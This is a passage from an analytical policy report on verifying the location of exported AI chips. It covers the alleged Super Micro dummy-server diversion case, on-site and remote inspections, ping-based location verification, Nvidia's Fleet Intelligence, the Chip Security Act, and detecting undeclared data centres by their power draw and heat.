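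If the allegations are true and all 2,107 units were dummies, an auditor could easily have exposed the fraud by trying to switch on any one of them. Company-1 could have made this harder by keeping a few genuine servers. But with 100 real servers among the 2,107, a single random test would have landed on a real one only about 5% of the time, and three tests would all have done so about once in 10,000 attempts. The serial numbers were no help because they were on stickers that somebody could move. Photographs wouldn't have helped either, because the Justice Department's published pictures of the August display show what an auditor would expect to see in a warehouse full of servers.

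The warehouses were suspicious because companies don't usually spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI servers and leave them in boxes. An auditor could have asked the landlord named on the leases whether the leases were real. The auditor could also have asked the electricity company how much power the building could draw, since 2,107 eight-chip servers would need over 21 megawatts to run.

An inspector might also have compared the count with total sales. If a server cost roughly $400,000, which is a guess, $2.5 billion would have bought over 6,000 of them. The difference doesn't prove anything, because the August audit may have covered only some of the orders and some purchases came later. But an auditor should have to explain it before finishing the audit.

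Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026. The Justice Department originally listed three charges of conspiracy, but The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts in the plea, including one concerning obstruction of justice. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, but other coverage does not confirm the new date.

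Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. In August 2026 the company announced that its independent directors had finished their own investigation (Supermicro, 2026). They found no evidence that management knew of the alleged smuggling or that the company had sold controlled products to banned customers (Fortune, 2026). The finding about sales is compatible with the charges, since the alleged scheme depended on selling to a company that was not banned. Super Micro has also received a grand jury subpoena covering its compliance programme, according to UA.News' *Supermicro appoints Mark Long as CFO*. Singapore's investigation into possible false declarations covers Super Micro as well as Megaspeed. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained on 13 November 2026 of limited cooperation from Super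 Micro, and that the company disputed this.

A company's own auditors are badly placed to investigate the people who bring in its largest orders. Super Micro set up an export-control programme around 2006, when it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. Twenty years later, its compliance staff allegedly did what such a programme requires and were overruled or deceived by senior colleagues.

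### Notice and randomness

Staging 2,107 servers with 100 workers takes time, so a surprise visit to the warehouses in August might have found the job half finished. A surprise visit would have helped less in December, when the dummies already existed. Inspectors therefore need both short notice, which stops people from preparing a deception, and a proper test, which exposes one already in place.

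The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades. Its standard safeguards agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice for routine inspections of plants with the most sensitive material, and a week's notice elsewhere. It also allows the agency to make some routine inspections at random without notice. A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, lets inspectors who are already at a site ask to see any other building there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

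Iraq ignored such deadlines in June 1991. Guards kept inspectors out of a barracks near Baghdad for about three days, and by the time the inspectors got in, the equipment they wanted to see was gone. A few days later, inspectors found a convoy carrying it out of another site, and soldiers fired warning shots while the inspectors took photographs. The equipment was a set of huge magnets for enriching uranium, which needed heavy lorries. AI chips would be easier to move, since servers with 32 of them would fit in a van.

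Delay would hinder chip inspectors more than it hinders nuclear inspectors, because uranium leaves traces. In 2003 Iran at first refused to let the IAEA take samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, and agreed only after altering the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. An H100 leaves no residue, so an inspector who arrives after it has been removed may find an empty rack and a large electricity supply, but nothing that identifies the chip or proves it was there.

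Operators have legitimate reasons to want some warning before an inspection. Designers of centrifuge plants for enriching uranium worried that inspectors would see secret technology, so the countries concerned agreed in the 1980s that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls within two hours of asking. This gives staff time to cover sensitive equipment but not to rearrange the plant. Data centres have similar secrets, such as network designs and customers' names, and two hours seems reasonable there too.

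Another nuclear practice might be even more useful. At some fuel factories, operators regularly record what they have produced in an electronic "mailbox", where they can't change the entries afterwards, and keep the items on site for an agreed time. Inspectors then arrive on random days at short notice and compare the items with the record. A data centre could similarly file a list of its servers and their positions every morning. If it borrowed 80 chips after hearing that inspectors were coming, the count wouldn't match that morning's list.

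Random inspections can leave some sites unvisited for a long time. If inspectors visit a site twice a year on known dates six months apart, the gap between visits is never longer than that, but the owner can divert chips in between and borrow replacements for the day of the inspection. If the visits come at random with the same average frequency, the owner can't prepare, but there is a 37% chance of no visit in any given six months. One visit on a random day in each half-year is a compromise, but an owner visited in January knows the next visit can't come before July. Inspectors should therefore occasionally return to a site soon after leaving it.

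The IAEA traditionally sets the interval between inspections by how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. It aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. Chips need no such conversion, and a buyer can plug in a stolen server on the day it arrives. Even inspectors who visited monthly would usually discover the loss after the chips were in use. Monthly inspections could still deter an owner who expects to be punished, and help investigators start looking for the chips while the evidence is recent.

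### Video calls and chips in the post

Sending inspectors to every site is expensive, but two cheaper methods might replace some visits. In a video inspection, the operator carries a camera around the building while the inspector gives directions. In a mail-in inspection, the inspector picks chips from the register and the owner sends them to a laboratory.

| | Physical visit | Video inspection | Mail-in inspection |
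|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest practical notice | Hours to weeks, depending on visas | Minutes | A day or more for packing and collection |
| Can it count the whole site? | Yes | Roughly, if the operator shows everything | No |
| Quality of testing | Good, with portable equipment | Limited to what the operator connects | Best, with laboratory equipment |
| Easiest way to cheat | Staged dummies, if nobody tests them | Staged rooms, altered video or forwarded answers | Fetching the requested chip from elsewhere |
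| Cost to the owner | A few hours of staff time | Under an hour or two of staff time | Days without the selected hardware |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) warns that video is easier to stage or manipulate than a physical visit, and that an owner could use AI to create a false feed. The inspector can make this harder with unpredictable requests, such as telling the operator to turn left, pull out the third server in the next rack, unplug its network cable and film the status lights. A prerecorded video would fail this test immediately, but a fake that responds in real time might pass. Even an authentic video can't show whether the machine in it is a working server.

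The inspector can ask for attestation during the video call, but must rely on the operator to ensure that the answer comes from the server on screen. If the operator unplugs a cable on camera, the server may still have another connection. Video therefore suits routine checks on firms that have something to lose, followed by a physical visit if anything looks wrong. It would have been of little use against the alleged Super Micro scheme, because the people who set up the dummy servers would also have been holding the camera.

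In mail-in inspection, the operator has no part in the test, and a laboratory can run every kind of authenticity test, from X-rays to fingerprints. But the owner has to deliver the right chip, and how much that proves depends on the deadline. A chip smuggled from Malaysia to Shenzhen could be back within a day or two, so meeting a two-week deadline would show little more than that the owner can still get hold of the chip.

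Mail-in inspection is also hard to use at large sites, because complete servers are too heavy for ordinary post. A sample of 59 servers takes 472 chips out of use, and if each would otherwise earn $2 an hour, a week's absence costs nearly $160,000. Some servers would come back damaged. Sending controlled chips abroad may require a licence, and chips could be diverted on any journey. The method makes more sense for a university department or a small company with a few plug-in cards, where an inspector's travel could cost more than the postage and the lost work. Such owners also most closely resemble a small private group, though the method would cover that group only if it had registered its chips.

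### Not enough inspectors

BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year on controlled goods of all kinds worldwide, and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. These figures come from Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Grunewald believes routine checks on AI chips are probably rare. The White House has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar, also writing for IAPS, doubts that even this would be enough.

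IAPS proposes that private auditors do most of the inspecting. Importers of certain goods would have to hire an auditing firm accredited by BIS. The firm might be an accountancy company, a testing company such as SGS or TÜV, or a new specialist. It would visit data centres at random, check the number of servers and examine a few more closely. BIS would approve each firm's audit plan, receive reports of suspected violations and penalise firms that did not carry out their plans. BIS could make audits a licence condition, or offer to waive the licence for buyers who accept them.

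Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. Grunewald also estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need a team of three for two to five months to start the programme and six to 14 people to run it.

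Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year, so BIS's current 1,500 checks a year would cover about 1.8 million chips if BIS did no other checks. The budget allows roughly $3,000 an inspection. That might pay two local auditors for a day or two but leaves little for flights or for 59 careful tests, so the estimate seems to rely on short visits in which the auditors count everything and test a few servers.

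Grunewald's estimate also relies heavily on chips being concentrated in large sites, and it assumes that auditors visit sites with more chips more often. In the simplest case, a million chips are divided equally among 140 sites, or about 7,100 per site. The auditors make 420 visits in six months, so each site receives an average of three random visits. The chance that a particular site receives none is e⁻³, or 5%, which gives the estimate's 95% if every visit to a site with a missing chip reveals the loss. If the same million chips are in 10,000 sites of 100 chips each, 420 random visits reach only about 4% of the sites, and getting back to 95% would take about 30,000 visits.

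An average can be misleading because real sites vary in size. Suppose there are 50 large data centres with 19,000 chips each and 500 small ones with 100 each, again a million chips in all. If auditors visited only the large sites, they would be almost certain to reach each one within six months. Those sites hold 95% of the chips, so the chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip would be almost exactly 95%. But auditors would never visit the 500 small sites, which hold 50,000 chips. Smugglers don't choose chips at random, and they would soon learn which sites auditors never visit. BIS should therefore set a minimum rate of visits for small sites as well as an average for all chips, even though this would raise the cost.

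Dummy servers are harder to detect than missing ones. A count will reveal an empty space, but if the owner of the 1,250-server site replaces one server with a convincing replica, 59 random tests have less than a 5% chance of picking it. The 95% figure is a reasonable target for missing chips but too optimistic for well-hidden ones.

Avellar is more cautious about on-site visits than Grunewald. She considers them too costly and labour-intensive to be routine and would save them for high-risk exports. Detection would start with remote timing checks, which is also the idea behind the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025. Visits that follow only from an alarm or a high risk score would miss an owner who has learnt to avoid both. At $3,000 each, some random visits seem affordable, at least to large data centres.

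The proposal's biggest weakness is that the importer hires the auditor. Importers have reason to avoid the most thorough firm, whether to save money or to hide smuggling. An auditor who reports a customer may lose that customer and worry others. The alleged events at Super Micro, including the "friendly" auditor and the entertainment budget, involved a company's own staff, but an outside firm that depends on repeat business would face similar temptations. Accreditation helps only if BIS can tell when an auditor has done a bad job.

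A field experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how to reduce the problem. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories also polluted less.

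BIS could copy this by charging importers a fee, assigning the auditors itself and repeating some of their inspections. This would reduce the competition on price and methods that IAPS hopes for, but the audits would cost only 0.005% of the purchase price, so there is little reason to economise. The repeat inspections would be harder to arrange, because checking one audit in ten would mean 84 government visits a year for every million chips. If a million chips were in Southeast Asia, the region's single officer would have to make more than three of these visits a fortnight, on top of every other kind of check.

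## Checking a chip's location remotely

An inspection shows where a server is on one day. Between visits, an inspectorate could use ping-based location verification (PLV), which times a chip's replies to a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near that server. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares the idea to Find My, Apple's service for locating lost devices, but PLV only gives the chip's maximum distance from the server, not its position on a map.

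### How a timed reply limits distance

Suppose a data centre in Singapore has an H100 and a trusted server, called a landmark, is elsewhere in the city. The landmark sends the chip an attestation challenge, starts a clock and stops it when the signed reply arrives. If the signature is valid, the landmark calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered:

d ≤ vt/2,

where v is the signal's speed and t is the time for the round trip. Light travels 299.8 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 150 km. A reply within 17 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 2,548 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

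Other parts of China are closer to Singapore. The southern tip of Hainan island is just under 2,000 km away, so a reply must arrive within 13 milliseconds to rule out that location.

| Reply time | Greatest possible distance | What the reply proves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | The chip is in or near Singapore |
| 13 ms | 1,949 km | It is not in mainland China or Hainan |
| 17 ms | 2,548 km | It is not in Shenzhen, but Hainan is possible |
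| 40 ms | 5,996 km | Very little, since even Beijing is possible |

Light travels about a third more slowly in glass fibre than in a vacuum, at roughly 200 km per millisecond, so a signal sent through fibre to Shenzhen and back would take at least 26 milliseconds. Using the slower speed in the formula would give a tighter limit on the chip's distance, but a smuggler with a faster link might then keep the chip beyond that limit undetected. Radio and lasers between satellites carry signals at nearly the full speed of light. The limit calculated from the vacuum speed holds whatever equipment the smuggler has.

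A relay doesn't help the smuggler either. If a chip in Shenzhen connects through a rented computer in Singapore, the challenge still has to reach Shenzhen and return, which takes over 17 milliseconds. The relay can't answer by itself because it doesn't have the chip's key, but a stolen copy of the key would defeat the test.

The 17 milliseconds also include the time the chip spends preparing its answer. If that takes 10 milliseconds, seven are left for travel, which is enough for about 700 km of fibre each way. Subtracting a typical preparation time from the total would be risky, because an owner who found a way to speed up the chip could place it 150 km farther away for every millisecond saved. A better design lets the chip and the landmark agree on a temporary key before the test. The chip can then answer with a short code made from that key, which is much quicker to produce than a full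 signature.

### Why a slow reply proves little

PLV can confirm that a chip is close to a landmark, because nobody can make a distant chip's reply arrive early. It can't show that a chip is far away, because a nearby chip's reply can also be slow. A chip in the building next door can take 40 milliseconds to answer if the network is congested, the server is busy or the internet provider sends the traffic through another country. The owner can also delay a reply deliberately.

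Landmarks can send many pings and use only the fastest reply. If a fifth of replies on a busy network arrive within the time limit, and the delays are independent, 20 pings have a 98.8% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of getting at least one that does. Repetition won't help if the cable takes a long detour. An honest owner would then need a landmark with a more direct route to the chip, or a visit from an inspector.

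Countries that border China are much harder to cover than more distant ones such as Singapore. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the border, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out a location in China. That is possible only if the data centre is very close to the landmark and the chip responds almost instantly.

The landmarks are cheap compared with the chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the main technical study of the method, puts their cost at under $1 million. The chips already have the hardware they need to communicate, so Nvidia would only have to update their firmware, the built-in software that runs them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s. The demonstration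 shows that the exchange works on real chips, but a test with a willing owner doesn't show how well the keys withstand an attack.

### Satellites and network addresses

Satellite positioning is far more precise, usually to within a few metres. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. But AI chips don't contain receivers, and the signals deliver only about a ten-quadrillionth of a watt to an ordinary antenna on the ground, so a roof and rows of steel racks can block them completely.

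An operator could put an antenna outside and run a cable to the servers, but the operator would then control the signal the servers receive and could use a simulator to imitate the satellites and produce a false position. Europe's Galileo satellites sign their navigation messages to prevent such imitation, but someone could receive the genuine signals in Singapore and rebroadcast them to a server in Shenzhen.

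Network-based methods estimate a computer's location from its internet address or the networks it connects to. They need no new equipment and often identify the right country when the owner is honest. But an owner can easily defeat them with a relay, since a chip in Shenzhen that connects through a relay in Singapore appears to have a Singaporean address.

| | PLV | Satellite positioning | Network-based location |
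|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Tens to thousands of kilometres, depending on delay | A few metres | City or country |
| New equipment | Landmark servers | A receiver and usually an outdoor antenna | None |
| Main way to cheat | Copy the chip's key | Supply false or rebroadcast signals | Send traffic through a relay |

Semiconductor Engineering also lists geofencing, which limits what a chip can do outside set boundaries. A geofenced chip would still need one of these methods to establish its location.

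### Chips that do not answer

PLV gives no information about a chip that is in transit, in storage, switched off or disconnected from the network. A smuggler has no reason to connect a stolen H100 to a landmark, so the usual sign of diversion would be a missing response. To notice one, officials need a register of the chips that should respond and a deadline by which each owner must bring its chips online.

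The alleged Super Micro scheme shows how this might work. The servers sent to China would never have responded to a landmark in Southeast Asia, and the dummies could not have signed a challenge, despite their stickers. If Company-1 had been required to connect every server within, say, 60 days of delivery, it would have had to explain why so many had not responded. By then the servers could have been running in China for weeks, and Company-1 could have claimed that its data centre wasn't ready, but investigators would have had a reason to visit. Trackers hidden in the freight could cover some of the journey.

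Chips also often stop responding for innocent reasons, such as breakdowns. If 2.5% of chips fail each year, about 480 in a million fail every week. If each repair takes four weeks, about 1,900 are silent at any time because of breakdowns alone. At a site with 10,000 chips, about 19 would be silent on average. If the owner secretly sold 80 chips, the increase would be obvious. Selling one eight-chip server would raise the number to about 27, which could easily happen by chance. Someone therefore has to check silent chips against repair records and, if a chip stays silent for long, ask to see it or proof that it was destroyed.

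PLV's main advantage over inspections here is that it can reveal a missing chip sooner. If chips are pinged weekly, one that disappears after installation will miss a check within seven days, while a site that inspectors visit twice a year could hide the loss for months.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. A chip in Singapore rented to a restricted Chinese firm would pass every location check.

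PLV would be even less useful against a small domestic group. The group's chips would be in the country where it lawfully bought them, so an accurate location check would show nothing wrong. The group could also disconnect the chips from the internet, since it can run a downloaded model offline. PLV could help only if domestic law required owners to register their chips and keep them responding to location checks. Even then, investigators would have only a list of chips that had stopped responding and the last address declared for each.

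### CSET's comparison of methods and costs

Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed the alternatives in an October 2026 study, *Tracking AI Chips*. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise says they applied these criteria to five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which included satellite, network-based and ping-based methods.

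Only physical inspections and PLV met all four criteria. None of the other methods was secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough. The CSET researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

They then simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare what the two methods cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. In every scenario, PLV detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. CSET's summary of the cost study concludes that combining PLV with a small number of physical inspections would probably be most effective. Feldgoise considers inspections especially useful for following up leads, and says PLV has serious limitations of its own.

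A rough calculation makes the result plausible. Grunewald's inspection programme would cost about $2.5 million a year for every million chips, and doubling the number of visits would roughly double that. Most of PLV's cost is in setting up the landmarks and software, so checking every chip weekly instead of monthly would add very little.

However, the ten million scenarios shouldn't inspire too much confidence. They can test many combinations of prices and detection rates, but they can't expose an error in an assumption they all share. One such error would be overlooking a flaw that lets smugglers extract keys from a whole generation of chips. If smugglers used it, PLV would fail for all those chips at once, though an inspector counting servers could still find the empty racks.

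A method can also detect more chips per dollar but fewer in total. Suppose PLV cost $1 million and found 1,000 diverted chips, while inspections cost $2.5 million and found 2,000. PLV would find 1,000 chips per million dollars, compared with 800 for inspections, but inspections would find twice as many overall. A government with a fixed budget might prefer PLV, while one that badly wanted to find the extra thousand would pay for both.

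### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already supplies many of the data centres that would have to answer such pings, and it has built a service that could do some of the location checking. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an optional software update that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers. Nvidia presented the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, mainly as a way for customers to monitor the health and inventory of their GPUs. It became generally available in May 2026.

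The customer installs an open-source program called an agent on each server. According to TecnoAndroid, the agent collects readings without changing anything and sends them to a cloud service run by Nvidia. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), citing The Register, lists power use, temperature, hardware status, configuration and network delay among the readings. The data is signed with a security certificate that Nvidia puts in the chip during manufacture. Nvidia's servers can then help confirm that the chips are still at the data centre named on the export licence.

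How much this proves depends on who measures the delay. If a trusted server sends the challenge and times the reply, Fleet Intelligence works like PLV. If the agent measures and reports the delay, a dishonest operator could alter the agent so the chip signs a false number. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not specified exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

The chip's age may also matter. According to TecnoAndroid, Fleet Intelligence supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but includes cryptographic attestation only for the newer two. If Fleet Intelligence doesn't use the attestation feature of the H100, a Hopper chip, it offers weaker evidence about an H100 than about a Blackwell chip.

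At first, customers could decline to install the software. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that it was therefore unlikely to do much against smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia later required computing providers in Southeast Asia to enrol to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips.

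On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the press release, in which Nvidia said the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is enough for a useful trial but a small part of what the company has sold. Nvidia also promised to continue visiting customers' sites after shipment.

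Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and didn't say which chip generations it covers or what happens to firms that refuse, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also found no published penalties or enforcement procedure. The requirement might not cover a front company that poses as an ordinary business rather than a neocloud.

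Accounts also differ on what Nvidia can see. Jacobs writes that the company can tell when its chips appear in forbidden regions, but Tom's Hardware says Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. Both could be true if Nvidia stores the data but lets customers decide when to share it. For an audit, BIS would need to know whether the customer can delete a chip from the record before officials inspect it.

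Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the sales it would be checking. BIS could reduce the problem by running some landmarks itself, or by having an independent organisation ping a random selection of the same chips.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

The United States may soon require location checks on exported chips. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate and the House. According to CSIS, the bill would apply to chips in categories 3A090 and 4A090 of the export control list, which cover advanced AI chips and equipment containing them. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, became a cosponsor. Reuters reported that he had earlier prepared a bill that would have given the Commerce Department six months to write rules.

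The bill requires such products to have a "chip security mechanism" when they leave the country. The Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) originally defined this very broadly, as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. A later draft published by the House Rules Committee added examples, including periodic on-site audits and periodic certifications by American-headquartered companies or their subsidiaries. PLV is another option, and the Commerce Department would choose among them.

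A company's certification is a written statement about where its chips are, not a cryptographic attestation from the chips themselves. It is only as reliable as the company and what its staff know. If Commerce accepted certifications alone, exporters could comply without using either method that CSET considers secure.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) says the revision drew on technical help from the administration and comments from industry, and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) records a vote of 42 to 0. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the revised text and compares its deadlines with the original ones:

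| Duty of the Commerce Department | Introduced in May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Require a mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Set up reporting of diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Require stronger mechanisms that it judges appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

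If the bill became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, exported chips might not need any mechanism until December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030. An amendment that Huizenga submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June kept the one-year deadline for the first mechanism. Commerce could act before these deadlines.

Companies would have to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* been illegally diverted to a country of concern. This covers chips that stop responding, which suits PLV because a smuggled chip is more likely to stop responding than to respond from the country it was smuggled to. Companies would get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before reporting. They would also have to report evidence of actual or attempted tampering, such as disabling a mechanism or feeding it false information.

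Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, identifies two other weaknesses in the bill. It calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. It also allows Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user but doesn't require it to. Without such a record, officials would struggle to notice a chip that had never responded.

Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that by October 2026 senators had included a companion version of the Chip Security Act in their annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders then agreed to put the Act in the final package, and Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed on 3 December. According to the journalist Maggie Eastland, the negotiators made few changes to the Act and to two other chip bills attached with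 it. On 4 December Congress still had to release and pass the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

Eastland describes the version under negotiation as requiring a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". The inventory monitoring option could help Nvidia argue that Fleet Intelligence satisfies the law. It could also allow the inventory tools that CSET found insufficiently secure. The effect would depend largely on the standards Commerce set.

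### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Foster gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November, which Newsroom America relays. He said that when he asked Nvidia's representatives about the bill's requirements during technical discussions, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the conversation. Foster also has an interest in the matter as a cosponsor of the bill. But Nvidia's decision later that month to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that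 location checks are infeasible in general. The checks remain largely untested against owners who attack their own chips.

Tech Policy Press also objected in 2025 that tracking chips worldwide in real time would need vast infrastructure and international cooperation. That would be a fair criticism of continuous tracking, but PLV can work with an occasional reply and a small network of landmarks. Isolated data centres could use the bill's option of on-site audits instead.

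Opponents also fear that the Act would lead to back doors, hidden ways for outsiders to enter or control a chip. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned the company about whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems, which Nvidia denies. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, responds in *The Chip Security Act* that the text explicitly forbids such mechanisms. But the clause it quotes only says that nobody may read the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofence. That stops Commerce from using this law to demand one, but it doesn't stop a manufacturer from adding one.

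PLV doesn't need any control over the chip, which only has to sign short messages. Adding software that answers outside signals still creates some risk, because attackers might exploit a mistake in it. A data centre could limit this risk by passing the pings through a gateway that accepts only messages of a fixed length and format. This would add little delay.

Concern about later measures is better founded. IAPS discusses how regulators could one day remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted places. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require owners to have a licence to operate advanced GPUs and chips to pass a check before they could connect. Someone who accepts location checks but opposes remote control therefore has reason to want the Act to ban kill switches outright.

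How much a location check reveals about a customer depends heavily on its design. A PLV reply reveals a chip's identity, the time and a rough maximum distance, and the export licence usually lists the address already. Fleet Intelligence also collects power use, processor activity and memory traffic. These could show when a customer is running a large job, which is commercially sensitive even if the agent never accesses the customer's data. A location audit doesn't need these readings, so BIS could accept only the signed reply and its timing.

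John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, argues in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that compulsory tracking could backfire if the aim is to preserve American leadership in AI, because foreign customers who distrust Washington might choose untracked chips from China or elsewhere. Supporters think buyers may gain something in return. The original bill anticipated larger and faster shipments to allied countries once exporters could show where their chips were, and the authorisation that BIS created for trusted foreign operators already worked in a similar way. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, those operators had to be able to prove their chips had not left the approved country, and BIS named delay-based checks as one way to do it.

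## Finding computing sites that nobody has declared

Location checks and inspections cover only registered chips. A smuggling ring, or a state that hid some of its stock before registration began, may run unregistered chips at an undeclared site. The site still needs electricity, gives off heat, and needs people to build, supply and repair it. Whether anyone notices it depends mainly on its size.

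### How much power a site draws

An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load. An eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, of which 575 watts go to the rest of the server. Allowing another 20% for network equipment, cooling and electrical losses brings the total to 1,530 watts per chip.

| H100s | Chips alone | Whole servers | With network and cooling | Rough comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
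| 16 | 11.2 kW | 20.4 kW | 24.5 kW | 20 American homes, or one average commercial building |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 1.28 MW | 1.53 MW | 1,300 homes, or six large supermarkets |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 127.5 MW | 153 MW | 130,000 homes, or 15% of the output of a large nuclear reactor |

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) also estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 150 megawatts.

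A search for sites above a fixed power level will miss more computing power with each new generation of chips, because newer chips do more work per watt. *Data Centers*, a list kept by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the computing power of the Colossus 2 site in Memphis at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and its power draw at 946 megawatts before cooling. That is about 850 watts per H100-equivalent, a third less than an H100 server needs per chip.

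### What outsiders could notice

| Trace | Who could observe it | What looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | The electricity company, or officials with its records | Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, factories that run all night |
| Waste heat | Anyone with a thermal camera on a satellite, aircraft or drone | Bakeries, laundries, greenhouses, cryptocurrency mines |
| Cooling equipment | Satellite and aerial analysts | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
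| Construction | Satellite analysts, neighbours, planning officials | Warehouses and declared data centres |
| Network traffic | Internet providers and intelligence agencies | Backups, video streaming, cloud services |
| Purchases of supporting parts | Suppliers, banks and customs officers | Hospitals, factories and declared data centres |
| People who know | Anyone they tell | Lawful projects that employees wrongly suspect |

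Satellite images become useful at about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). That is about 10,000 H100s at the paper's allowance of one kilowatt per chip, or about 6,500 at the fuller allowance above. A site of this size usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

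The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single experiment in 2025, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four sites are too few to show where the detection limit is, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Any such program will also flag some buildings that aren't data centres, but because buildings don't move, analysts can check them again in another season or send someone to drive past.

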